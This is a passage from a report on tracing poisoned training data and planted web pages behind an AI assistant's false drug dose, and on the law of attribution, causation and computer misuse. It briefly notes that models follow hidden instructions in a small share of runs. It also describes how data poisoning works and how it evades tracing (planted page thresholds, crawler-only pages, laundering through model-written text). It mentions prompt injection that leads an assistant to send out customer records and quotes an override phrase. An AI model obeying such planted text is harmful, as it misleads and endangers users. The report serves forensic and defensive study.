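CodeTracer missed at most 3 per cent of the planted files across eight attacks and three kinds of unsafe code. A trace took 47 seconds and cost $0.33. When the researchers removed the files it had traced, the attacks' success rate fell from between 17 and 89 per cent of test prompts to at most 3 per cent, which is good evidence that those files, taken together, caused the behaviour. CodeTracer also remained accurate when attackers knew how it worked. It missed 5 per cent of planted files when they padded the unsafe code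 with irrelevant code, and 2 per cent when they added comments telling the language model to ignore it.

But each trace also wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 ordinary files. The paper gives this false positive rate as 0.00, which is correct to two decimal places. Because there were only 20 planted files to find, more than half of the flagged files were ordinary in every such test, and nearly four fifths were in the worst one. Of the 480 or so ordinary files that reached the final step, between 5 and 15 per cent were wrongly flagged, much like the last row of the table above.

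A developer cleaning up its data loses almost nothing by deleting 72 harmless files, but being named as suspects in a sabotage case would be serious for the people who wrote them. Someone would have to read every flagged file before accusing anyone, which is at least possible with fewer than a hundred. Because CodeTracer never passes on more than 500 candidates, the number of files to read stays manageable even in a huge collection. The researchers repeated one set of tests with 8 million ordinary files, and CodeTracer still missed at most 2 per cent of the planted ones.

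CodeTracer also works without examining the model's internals. It finds files that resemble the bad output, and only the removal test shows that they caused it. An investigator might be able to trace a false dose in a similar way, by searching for pages that give the same figure for the same drug. But a dose is much simpler than a piece of unsafe code, so an innocent page might contain the same number for a different reason, such as a dose for a different condition.

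### What has worked at scale, and what it costs

| Study | What the researchers traced | Data searched | Result | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Planted passages in a retrieval database | Three public question sets with their databases | 97.4–99.6% classified correctly | Not reported here |
| Shan and colleagues | Planted examples in image and malware classifiers | Up to 2.6 million examples | At least 96.8% found | 2 minutes to 3.5 hours on one processor |
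| Gao, Quan and colleagues | Planted files in a fine-tuned code model | 80,000 files, and 8 million in one set of tests | At least 97% found | 47 seconds and $0.33 per trace, for 80,000 files |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | Sentences behind a learned fact | Sample of about 5 million sentences | At most 35% of the top ten mention both halves of the fact | About 730 processor-hours to repeat every experiment, including training |

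The evidence is weaker for larger language models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and others of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests tracing on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, including some with planted backdoors, but the planted examples were in the fine-tuning data, so there was far less to search. It also points out that real training collections have no record of the correct answers. Researchers can measure accuracy only where they know which documents are planted, so the error rate on a real commercial training set is unknown.

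Searching all the training data could also take roughly as much computing power as another training pass through it. TrackStar and K-FAC go through the data once to estimate the curvature, scoring requires a gradient for every document, and calculating gradients is most of the computation in training. Researchers therefore score a sample, but a random sample of 5 million documents from a billion would contain, on average, about one of the 250 planted ones.

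A developer investigating version A would therefore do better to start with an ordinary text search for the drug and the false figure. This takes little computation and can work surprisingly well. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, a 2025 study by Chang and others found that a standard keyword search beat TrackStar at finding documents that state a given fact. The developer could then group the results by site and wording, and have a copy of the model forget each group in turn. As a control, the developer should also have a copy forget the same number of harmless pages about the drug, to check whether forgetting almost anything on the subject changes the answer.

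Training smaller models with and without the suspect pages would be a cleaner test of what the pages can do, but the results might not hold for the full model, since some planted effects get stronger with size and others get weaker. Retraining the full model without the pages would be the most direct test and by far the most expensive. Even then, the developer might need several runs to rule out chance.

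### What defeats tracing

The simplest obstacle is missing data. A deployer may delete its logs after a few weeks, before the customer's lawyer asks for them. On the training route, every method above needs the training data, and most also need the model's parameters. The customer and the pharmacy chain have neither, so only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can use these methods. Even the developer may lack the gradients from training. Gao, Quan and colleagues designed their system to work without them because large companies generally don't store gradients.

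Copies also make the source harder to trace. If 150 nearly identical pages survive filtering, the false dose may depend on all of them together rather than on any one page. Software that removes duplicates may discard the attacker's page and keep a copy from an innocent site that quoted it, so the training data leads to the wrong website. Crawl dates may help to show which version came first, but a crawler can reach the copy before the original. A search for the exact words fails when the wording varies, whether the variation comes from a service like Poison Fountain or from software that rewrites pages before training.

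Tracing gets harder when a developer trains its model on text that another model wrote. Suppose the first model learned the false dose from planted pages and repeated it in a million practice answers, which a second company then used as training data. A search of the second company's data would find the practice answers but none of the attacker's pages. The investigator would have to persuade the first company to search its own data, and might find that the first model was also trained on another model's text. Unless each company recorded where its text came from, the investigator could trace the harmful output only to a machine-written answer with no web address.

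Some outputs have no single source. In the Wikipedia experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, the full model knew about 660 of the facts that the text supported. The researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained the model again. It lost 261 of those facts but still got about 400 right. Some supporting sentences may have slipped past the filter, and the model may have guessed well from related facts. A model could arrive at a wrong dose in the same way, for instance by mixing up two drugs with similar names. An influence function would still rank some document first, so a top ranking does not prove that any page was to blame.

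People can also manipulate the scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train one model together without sharing their data, and a central server scores how much each has contributed. It shows that one dishonest participant could raise its own score by adding a small amount of artificial data, chosen to fill gaps in its existing data. The scores of most honest participants fell, but the model stayed about as accurate as before, so the usual checks did not reveal the manipulation.

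Someone who publishes web pages has less control than a participant in that system, who can see the shared model after every round and adjust. An attacker in the dosage case would also want the opposite result, which is for the blame to fall on someone else. Still, the experiment shows that one party's data can change the scores of others who did nothing wrong. An attacker might try to exploit this with decoy pages, but none of these studies tests that on web data.

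The manipulation can also happen after the harm. CodeTracer and RAGForensics both begin with a user's report, and Gao, Quan and colleagues acknowledge that someone could invent one. They suggest having a person review reports first. A developer with its own logs could also check whether the conversation took place. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns of a subtler risk, that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim and leave out the ones that don't. A developer that wanted to blame an outside attacker, or a website owner that wanted to avoid blame, could run several methods and show only the most convenient ranking. To guard against this, both sides could agree on the method, the model version and the removal test before anyone sees the results.

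## Identifying who planted the page and proving cause in court

An investigator who has found the pages behind a false dose still doesn't know whom the customer can sue. A web address shows where someone published a page, but connecting the address to a person takes other evidence.

### From a page to a person

Old captures of a page by Common Crawl or the Internet Archive sometimes contain details that the owner later removed, such as an email address or the logo of the firm that built the site. However, the attacker may have copied somebody else's logo or kept the archive's crawler out. The date of a capture also proves only that the page existed by then, and the attacker may have published it months earlier.

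If the planted text is on someone else's site, the edit history may help. *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, gives an example. A French Wikipedia article on the situation in the Red Sea appeared in December 2023, and the next day a user added two links to a pro-Russian site. The history records the wording and time of the edit, but identifies the user only by username.

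Registrars and hosting companies hold names, contact details and network addresses. *ARCANE* (2026), a paper on identifying repeat attackers, notes that VPNs and "bulletproof" hosts, which ignore complaints, soon made such records unreliable. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) classifies 10.7 per cent of about 1.52 million domains as compromised, mainly because they were long-established sites that someone had put to malicious use. The registered owner of such a site may therefore be another victim. Eight of the ten most used hosting addresses in the study belonged to Cloudflare, which relays traffic for huge numbers of unrelated sites, so two sites that share an address may have no other connection.

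Registration times can be more useful. Over 77 per cent of the attackers' domains with registration data were registered in bulk, and the largest batch was 2,168 domains in one day. If 300 dosage sites were registered within an hour, they probably have a single owner, although the times don't identify the owner.

Payment records for the domains and hosting may also identify the attacker, but a private claimant usually needs a court order to see them. In the US, the claimant can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and seek the court's permission to subpoena the registrar, the host or the payment company. English courts can order an innocent intermediary to identify a wrongdoer through a Norwich Pharmacal order. Each answer may lead only to another intermediary. The trail ends if the attacker used a stolen card, the host is in a country that ignores the order, or a company has already deleted its logs.

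### How investigators named the operator of the Pravda network

The Pravda network, the Russian campaign described earlier, shows how much investigators can establish from public evidence. VIGINUM analysed 193 of its sites between September and December 2023. To find the server behind the French-language site, the analysts tested all 255 addresses in a range that related sites used. Four other "pravda" sites shared that server's address and had the same page structure and design.

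The name came from old captures. In part two of the report, VIGINUM describes archived pages with the logo of TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea, next to the Russian words for "development and technical support". Still older captures contained an email address belonging to Yevgeny Shevchenko, who heads the company. VIGINUM was much surer of some conclusions than others:

| Conclusion | Main evidence | VIGINUM's confidence |
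|---|---|---|
| Two groups of sites share one infrastructure | Neighbouring network addresses, identical site icon, similar design | "High degree of confidence" |
| TigerWeb and its directors helped create the network | Archived logos and email address, a link on the company's own site | Confirmed |
| TigerWeb works as a contractor within Russia's influence apparatus | Similarities to Inforos, a network the US links to Russian military intelligence | Hypothesis |
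| Who ordered the work | None | Unknown |

A year later, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst also traced the network to TigerWeb, using partly different evidence. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) describes fourteen news sites with the same Google advertising code as TigerWeb's site. The code directs advertising income to an account, so a stranger who copied it would be giving that income away. Several early sites had also shared a network address with TigerWeb. This is good support for the attribution, but the two investigations were not fully independent because both relied on archived logos.

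The EU imposed sanctions on Shevchenko and TigerWeb in July 2025. The draft *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (Council of the European Union, 2025) holds Shevchenko responsible for implementing and supporting policies attributable to the Russian government, which goes further than VIGINUM did. Its short statement of reasons describes the sites and their content but gives no evidence of an order or payment from the state. A civil court would expect the claimant to provide such evidence.

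Sanctions don't compensate anyone, and these didn't stop the network. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that the network still publishes in more than eighty languages on over 150 sites. In February 2026, twenty of the sites repeated a story from a Belgian radio station's website about a phone call that probably never took place. Someone injured by a page like that could name the publisher without knowing who made up the story.

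Leaked documents can reveal plans and clients that server records can't. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes files from the Social Design Agency, another sanctioned Russian company, with plans for Wikipedia-style sites meant to influence people and chatbots. In court, the customer would have to show that such files were genuine and that the plan led to the pages in question.

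### When a state is behind the attack

Even if the customer can prove that a foreign government ordered the 300 pages, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign states from lawsuits in the US unless an exception applies. One exception, quoted in Anderson Kill's *Overcoming Immunity of Foreign Govt Cyberattack Sponsors* (2023), covers personal injury "occurring in the United States" through a state's wrongful act. Courts have read this exception narrowly, so it may not cover the customer's injury even though the injury seems to fit.

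In *Doe v. Ethiopia*, a man in the US sued Ethiopia over spyware that had reached him by email. A federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case in 2017, ruling that the entire tort had to occur in the US and that this one had not, because the sender was abroad. Martin (2021), in *Hacks Dangerous to Human Life*, reports that courts in two more federal appeals circuits had adopted this rule. The Democratic National Committee lost its case against Russia over hacked emails in 2019, when a court in New York found that no exception to Russia's immunity from suit applied, according to the legal research service Midpage. A foreign government that writes and uploads the false dose from abroad would have the same defence.

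Even a state that carried out the attack from inside the US might be immune, because the statute keeps immunity for claims arising out of "misrepresentation, deceit" (wording that Anderson Kill also quotes). A page that gives a false dose is arguably a misrepresentation or deceit.

Commercial activity is a separate exception to state immunity. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, relied on it to let the family of a passenger killed on flight MH17 pursue the Russian state-owned bank Sberbank. Planting propaganda is much less clearly commercial. A privately owned contractor like TigerWeb would not have a state's immunity, but a US court would struggle to collect 200,000 from a company in Crimea.

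### Proving cause when several people planted pages

If the customer has a defendant they can sue, they must prove that the defendant's conduct caused the injury, usually by the but-for test. *Can Causal Discovery Algorithms Help in Generating Legal Arguments?* (2026) applies the test to a couch that blocks a fire exit. The couch is a but-for cause of a death if the person would have survived without it there.

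Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) that chance affects the result of training, so the answer for a trained model may be a probability. Suppose a developer trains 20 small models with the planted pages and 20 without, and the false dose appears in 18 of the first set and 6 of the second. About 6 of the 18 errors would have happened anyway, so the chance that the pages caused any one of them is about 12 in 18, or 67 per cent. That would satisfy the civil standard of more likely than not. If 10 of the models without the pages also gave the false dose, the figure would be 44 per cent and the claim would fail. American courts have used similar arithmetic in cases about drugs and chemicals. The calculation here assumes that the small models behave like the real one.

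The but-for test fails when there are more planted pages than the attack needed. Suppose it takes 250 pages to teach the model the false dose, and five unconnected authors each get 50 into the training data. Without any one of them, there would be only 200 pages and the model would not give the false dose, so all five are but-for causes. If a sixth author adds another 50, removing any one author still leaves 250, so none of the six is a but-for cause and all of them would escape liability under the test.

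Legal theorists avoid this result with the NESS test. As *AUDITA* (2026) states it, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of actual conditions. Any five of the six authors make a sufficient set, and each of the five is necessary to that set, so all six are causes. Courts have reached similar results through several doctrines of their own.

American courts often ask whether the defendant's conduct was a **substantial factor** in the harm. In a Minnesota case from 1920, a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property, and the railway couldn't avoid liability by blaming the other fire. In version A, the developer could remove the influence of the first author's pages from one copy of the model, the second author's from another, and both authors' from a third. If only the third copy stops giving the false dose, either set of pages was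 probably enough to cause it, and both authors are liable. The American Law Institute's current restatement of tort law extends this idea to cases like that of the six authors, where no one's pages were enough alone. Someone who planted two pages out of 300 could still argue that their contribution was trivial.

English courts use a test of **material contribution**. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a worker developed lung disease from dust, only some of which was the employer's fault. The House of Lords held that it was enough that this portion had materially contributed to the disease. The case is a good comparison if every planted page makes the false dose a little more likely, but a weaker one if nothing happens below a threshold, as in the experiment where 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded. The customer would also have to show that the defendant's pages reached the training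 data. For mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, English courts have accepted proof that an employer increased the risk, but they have kept that exception narrow.

**Alternative liability** can help when a claimant can't prove which of several defendants caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California fired carelessly, one of them hit the claimant in the eye, and nobody could tell which. The court made each hunter prove that he wasn't responsible. The doctrine would help a customer if two authors planted pages, only one author's pages got through the filters, and the records that would identify that author had been lost. But the customer would normally have to bring both authors to court, which is difficult if one is anonymous. Both must also have done something wrong, so the doctrine can't help a court choose between an attacker and someone who posted the wrong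 dose by honest mistake.

**Market share liability** comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it in pregnancy. The daughters couldn't identify which company had made their mothers' pills, so the California court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. If three known authors had planted 60 per cent of the surviving pages, they would together owe the customer 120,000, and the customer would not recover the other 80,000. This approach is the least promising because planted pages, unlike the interchangeable pills, differ in length and wording, and because most courts have refused to apply the rule to other products.

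None of these doctrines removes the need to show that a company's carelessness made a difference. Filters like C4's would let through about 150 of the 300 pages, and filters like FineWeb's only about 40. If the model needed 100 pages to learn the false dose, a developer that carelessly chose the weaker filters caused the harm. If 30 pages were enough, the choice made no difference, because the model would have learned the false dose with either set of filters. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) adds that proving each company's share is difficult when different companies supply the data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it.

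### Getting the evidence from the developer

The customer has only a screenshot, the pharmacy has its logs, and the developer has the model and the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call these positions black-box, grey-box and white-box access. They point out that the evidence most likely to explain an incident is often the hardest for the affected party to reach. In their invented example, a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer can link this to poisoned training examples with high confidence, the firm using the assistant can reconstruct part of what happened, and an outside regulator can show only that the harmful behaviour occurred.

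US civil procedure can narrow this gap through discovery, in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial if the cost is proportionate. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) found a recurring "Catch-22" in AI cases, where claimants need evidence to justify their request for disclosure but the company holds that evidence. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 disputes they surveyed over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. The customer would also do better to sue the developer than to sue the pharmacy alone, because companies outside the lawsuit are better protected against demands for evidence.

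The *New York Times* case against OpenAI and Microsoft best shows what a search of training data might look like. OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines on which to look for their articles. After the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, programs and results on one machine disappeared. The *Times* blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the system. The newspapers later asked OpenAI to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements, a request OpenAI called too burdensome. According to Cen and colleagues, the search now appears to rely on web addresses and matching six-word sequences.

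The customer in version A could ask for the same. A search by address would find the 300 pages if the customer already knew the domains, and a search for a six-word sequence giving the false dose would find exact copies elsewhere. Neither search would find a paraphrase on an unknown site. The customer could also ask the developer to run an agreed removal test on the developer's own computers. Cen and colleagues suggest such substitutes when a company has good reasons not to hand over the model.

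### When the records no longer exist

In US federal courts, a party must take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit. If it doesn't, and evidence is lost that can't be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

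If the pharmacy deletes logs after 30 days and the customer complains on day 10, the pharmacy has to stop the deletion. If the complaint arrives on day 60, the logs are already gone and the pharmacy has probably broken no rule. A developer that discarded its raw training data years before the injury has probably broken no rule either, and the customer still has to prove the case without that data.

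Surviving logs may also omit pages that the software fetched. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, notes that tamper-evident logs can prove that nobody altered the entries, but not that the log is complete.

### An influence score as expert evidence

Suppose the developer did keep everything, and the customer's expert ranks one of the attacker's pages as the most influential document behind the false dose. In a federal court, the judge decides whether the jury may hear this. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the customer must show that the opinion probably rests on enough data and on a reliable method, reliably applied. The Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert* (1993) lists questions that judges commonly ask. On current evidence, an influence score would do unevenly:

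- **Has anyone tested the method?** Yes, on small models and in artificial settings. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that checking a score by retraining is usually infeasible.
- **Have other scientists reviewed it?** Yes, although some of their studies are critical of it.
- **What is its error rate?** Nobody knows for a commercial training set, and the scores did poorly on facts in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment.
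- **Are there standards for using it?** There is no agreed standard, so two experts may rank the same pages differently.
- **Do specialists accept it?** They accept it as a research tool. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say investigators should treat such results as indicators and not as automatic proof of cause.

A judge could reasonably exclude the score if it were the only evidence that the page caused the answer. The expert would have a stronger case using the score to choose which pages to test, then reporting the results of a controlled removal test. Some state courts apply the older *Frye* test, which depends mainly on whether specialists generally accept the method. In the EU, national courts apply their own rules on evidence.

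The defence needs access too. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey court ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code after noting that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven studies said to validate it. An AI developer that relies on its own secret ranking to blame an outside attacker could face a similar objection.

### What companies have to record

Much of this difficulty comes from how companies build the systems. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) urged researchers to "architect for forensics", with systems that raise an alert during an attack and keep suitable logs, and plans for investigating and recovering afterwards. Eight years later, Dehghantanha and Homayoun are still asking for a basic part of this, a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an answer to the exact model version, settings and retrieved pages that produced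 it.

The EU's AI Act sets some record-keeping and reporting duties for systems it classes as high-risk, and these take effect in stages. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun summarise it, Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, Article 18 covers technical documentation and Article 19 covers keeping the logs. Article 26 requires deployers to tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident, and Article 73 requires providers to report it. These rules would apply to the pharmacy's assistant only if it counted as high-risk, as certain kinds of medical device do.

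Even then, the articles on logging are much more useful for version B than for version A, because they cover what a system does in operation and don't require a developer to keep every page it trained on. Logs must generally be kept for at least six months, but an injured person in England usually has three years to sue. A customer who waits a year to see a lawyer may find that the pharmacy has lawfully deleted the only record of which page the assistant read. The EU's new product liability rules may help such a claimant through disclosure duties and presumptions, but in the US the safest step is to send the pharmacy and the developer a written demand to preserve the evidence within days of the injury.

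## Computer misuse law and the person who plants the content

An investigator who can name the attacker in the dosage case must still find a law that the attacker broke. The attacker put 300 pages on their own websites, where other people's software read them, and never broke into a computer. It is unsettled whether this can be a crime under hacking laws, and the answer depends a good deal on how each statute is worded.

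The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Prosecutors enforce it, and some victims can sue under it. Two of its offences might apply to planted content: accessing a computer without authorization, and sending something that damages a computer.

### Access without authorization

The access offence covers anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or going beyond the access they have. It applies to practically every computer on the internet.

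The Supreme Court narrowed the offence in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant who searched a police database for a licence plate in exchange for money. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. In *Van Buren v. United States*, Barrett (2021) held for the majority that he had not committed the offence, because he was entitled to use the database and only his reason was improper. Her test is whether the gate to the information is up or down. An employee who may open Folder Y commits no offence by opening it for a bad reason, but does commit one by getting into Folder X, which is closed to them. Barrett left open whether the gate has to be a technical one, as ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* points out.

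The access offence doesn't apply to either version of the dosage case, because the attacker doesn't bypass any access restriction or get information from anyone's computer. It would apply if the attacker had broken into a respected medical site to post the false dose, but the victim of that crime would be the site's owner.

The case is harder when a hidden command on a web page leads the pharmacy's assistant to send customer records to the attacker. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, argues that this falls into a gap in the law, because the attacker passes no gate and the assistant passes only gates that are open to it. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, see the same difficulty, because an innocent user's software does the accessing without the user's knowledge. For poisoned training data, they consider the argument that the user or the model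 is merely the attacker's conduit, but they call it novel and aren't sure a court would accept it.

The conduit argument may be stronger than they suggest. Another federal statute, section 2(b) of Title 18, punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. Prosecutors have long used it against people who commit crimes through an unwitting person. The attacker could not lawfully open the pharmacy's customer records, so a prosecutor could argue that tricking the assistant into opening them is also a crime. This would close much of Khanna's gap for stolen records, but it wouldn't help with the false dose, because nobody opens anything they shouldn't.

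### The comparison with SQL injection

People who think prompt injection is already illegal often compare it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website may insert whatever a visitor types into a search box into a command to its database. If the site doesn't check the text first, a visitor can type something that the database treats as part of the command, and the database may then reveal or delete records. The computer crime scholar Orin Kerr has called such attacks "unauthorized and illegal". *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) argues that prompt injection deserves the same treatment, since both attacks use carefully chosen text to get past a restriction in the code.

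Kilovaty is writing about users who type prompts into a chatbot. The comparison with SQL injection is weaker for a planted web page, because an SQL attacker sends text to the victim's server, whereas the page stays on the attacker's own site until somebody fetches it. The comparison fails if the page only states a false dose, as in version B. SQL injection works because the database executes data as a command, but the assistant correctly treats the false dose as a statement.

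Even when the command is hidden, a court would have to decide whether a model's training to ignore such commands counts as a gate. Kerr distinguishes a "real barrier" from a "speed bump", and Kilovaty admits that the distinction is hard to apply to AI. In the tests by Khodayari and colleagues described earlier, closed-source models followed hidden instructions in 0.6 per cent of runs. That low rate suggests a real barrier, but the failures, about one in 170 runs, occur at random, which is unusual for a gate.

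### Transmissions that cause damage

The damage offence is more promising for a prosecutor because it doesn't require access. It applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and by doing so intentionally damages a computer without authorization.

In an earlier paper with other colleagues, Siva Kumar and Albert considered a case much like version A, an experiment in which researchers poisoned a medical dataset and changed the doses for a tenth of patients by 359 per cent. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought such an attack could plausibly violate the CFAA, because a prosecutor could describe the poisoned examples as code that damaged the model. They were less sure about systems that learn from open-ended input, such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016. A model trained on the open web is arguably closer to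 Tay than to the medical case, because its developer expects to collect a lot of nonsense.

In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) think the law could be read either way on whether tricking a model counts as hacking. In one of their examples, a start-up asks the public to rate behaviour as risky or cautious and uses the ratings to train a credit-scoring model. A group of teenagers upload thousands of pictures of skateboarders and rate them all as cautious. One of the teenagers, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, then gets a loan and defaults. The teenagers have corrupted the model, but they have used the system as the company set it up.

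Whether the CFAA covers the dosage case depends on how a court reads four parts of the offence.

**Transmission.** A web server transmits a page, in the everyday sense, whenever a crawler requests it. The closest thing to judicial guidance comes from a 2008 case in which Boston's transit authority tried to stop MIT students from giving a conference talk on how to ride the subway for free. The authority argued that the talk would transmit harmful information to a computer. According to Albert and colleagues, the judge said at a hearing that the statute probably didn't mean publishing to an audience, and that "information" should have a technical meaning like the words around it. The parties settled, so this was only a remark, but it would help an attacker whose pages are public and in plain English.

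The remark would help less if the attacker's server showed the pages only to crawlers, as servers that use Poison Fountain do, because the pages would then have no human audience. A hidden command fits the statute better still. Albert and colleagues cite a federal court in Georgia that defined the statutory terms as "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something". Courts have also read "transmission" more broadly when public safety was at stake. Calo and colleagues cite *United States v. Mitra*, in which the court applied the offence to a man who had jammed a police and emergency radio system.

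Under the Act, damage means that a computer system, its programs or the data it holds have become less intact or less available (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*). In *Pulte Homes*, where a union had flooded a company with calls and emails, a federal appeals court held that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound computer system or makes it less usable. Albert and colleagues think damage is most likely when the effect on a model lasts and reaches other users.

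Version A meets that description because the planted pages have changed the model's parameters, every customer who asks may get the false dose, and the developer may have to retrain the model. The defence would reply that the model is learning from whatever it reads, as its developer built it to do. The prosecution's case is much weaker in Version B because nothing in the pharmacy's system has changed. If someone deletes the page, the assistant goes back to giving the right dose. The customer's injury doesn't count as damage under Barrett's reading of the Act, which limits the definition to technological harm, such as corrupted files.

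The attacker must know that they are causing a transmission and must also intend the damage, which courts take to mean that damage was their conscious objective. A jury could infer this intent from 300 near-identical pages that only crawlers can see. But someone who posts a false dose to hurt human readers, without thinking about AI, doesn't intend to damage a computer. Oddly, a person who tried to poison people directly might therefore have a better defence to this charge than one who set out to corrupt a model.

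The CFAA's damage offence depends on whether the developer authorised the damage, and agreeing to read the whole web does not authorise sabotage. An attacker could cite *United States v. Kane*, in which a gambler discovered that pressing certain buttons in a certain order made a poker machine declare him the winner. The court would not apply the CFAA because he had not got round any security, and the attacker could say the same about planting content for a crawler that collects everything it finds. However, *Kane* was about access, and the damage offence is worded differently.

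On balance, version A is a possible but untested CFAA case, and version B without a hidden command is a poor one.

### Reasons for a narrow reading

A court that stretched the Act to cover planted pages would have trouble setting a limit. Calo and colleagues compare someone who defaces a stop sign to make a driverless car speed up and someone who wears make-up designed to confuse facial recognition. Both deliberately feed a machine misleading input. If the first commits a computer crime, a traveller who wears the make-up to avoid government cameras at an airport might commit one too. American courts are supposed to resolve serious doubt of this kind about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

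Free speech is a further obstacle. Albert and colleagues doubt that punishing someone under the damage offence for an English sentence such as "Ignore your instructions" would survive a First Amendment challenge. They also offer the counter-argument that courts have given less protection to instructions that people are meant to follow mechanically. Knowingly publishing a false dose that puts someone in hospital is much less sympathetic speech, but a court's interpretation of the statute has to apply to everyone.

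Researchers also have reason to worry, because the CFAA does not exempt them. The team that invented bixonimania, for example, deliberately put false medical papers where chatbots would find them. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but as Albert and colleagues say, a later administration could change that policy, and it doesn't stop a company from suing.

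### Punishment and compensation

The CFAA punishes attempts as well as completed offences. This could matter in version A, because a prosecutor who charged an attempt would not have to prove that the pages survived filtering or caused the wrong answer. The prosecutor would only have to show that the attacker intended to damage the model and took a substantial step towards doing it.

The maximum sentence for a first completed offence is one year if the damage has none of the consequences listed in the Act. It rises to ten years if the offence causes physical injury, interferes with someone's medical care or costs victims at least $5,000 in a year. An attacker who knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury can get 20 years, and one who knowingly or recklessly causes a death can get life.

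The customer would find the Act less useful. It lets anyone who suffers "damage or loss" sue the violator, and physical injury is one of the circumstances that allow a civil claim. But the Act defines loss mainly as the cost of responding to the offence, restoring the system and doing without it in the meantime, which doesn't easily cover a hospital bill. The developer's claim for the cost of finding the pages and retraining the model fits that definition better. The customer also can't use the Act against the developer, because it rules out claims for negligent design of software.

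### The UK and the EU

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may fit planted content better. Under section 3, a person commits an offence if they do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, know that it is unauthorised, and intend to impair the operation of a program or the reliability of data. Being reckless about whether the act will cause such impairment is also enough. The prosecution doesn't have to show that any impairment followed, or that the attacker had a particular computer in mind.

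"Reliability" describes what goes wrong when a model learns a false dose. In a 2002 extradition case about an attack on the financial data company Bloomberg, the High Court accepted that making a computer record a message as coming from the wrong person affects the reliability of its data. The computer in that case was working properly but recorded false information.

The harder question is whether publishing the pages is unauthorised. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer and argued that any company with an email address consents to receiving email. The High Court held that this consent did not extend to emails sent to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, a developer that sends out a crawler consents to receiving ordinary pages, including those with honest mistakes, but probably not pages written to corrupt its model. The attacker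 would answer that Lennon sent his emails to the company, whereas a crawler fetches the page itself. A court would also have to accept that publishing on one's own server is an act "in relation to" someone else's computer.

If the prosecution succeeds on these points, the maximum sentence is ten years. Section 3ZA creates a more serious offence for unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage to human welfare, including illness and injury. It carries a life sentence in the worst cases.

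The EU's Directive 2013/40 sets the minimum that member states' hacking laws must cover. Article 4 covers seriously hindering or interrupting an information system, and Article 5 covers deleting, damaging or altering data on one. A model that is wrong about only one drug has hardly been seriously hindered. Article 5 is closer, because training on the planted pages alters the model's parameters, but the developer's own software makes that change. Member states can go further than the directive, so a French or German prosecutor would start from national law.

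| | US: CFAA damage offence | UK: section 3 | EU: Articles 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Causing a transmission | Any unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Interfering with a system or its data without right |
| State of mind | Intent to damage | Intent or recklessness | Intent |
| Actual effect needed | Damage, unless the charge is attempt | None | Serious hindrance, or loss or alteration of data |
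| Victim can sue under it | Yes, within limits | No | Depends on national law |

### When fraud or defamation fits better

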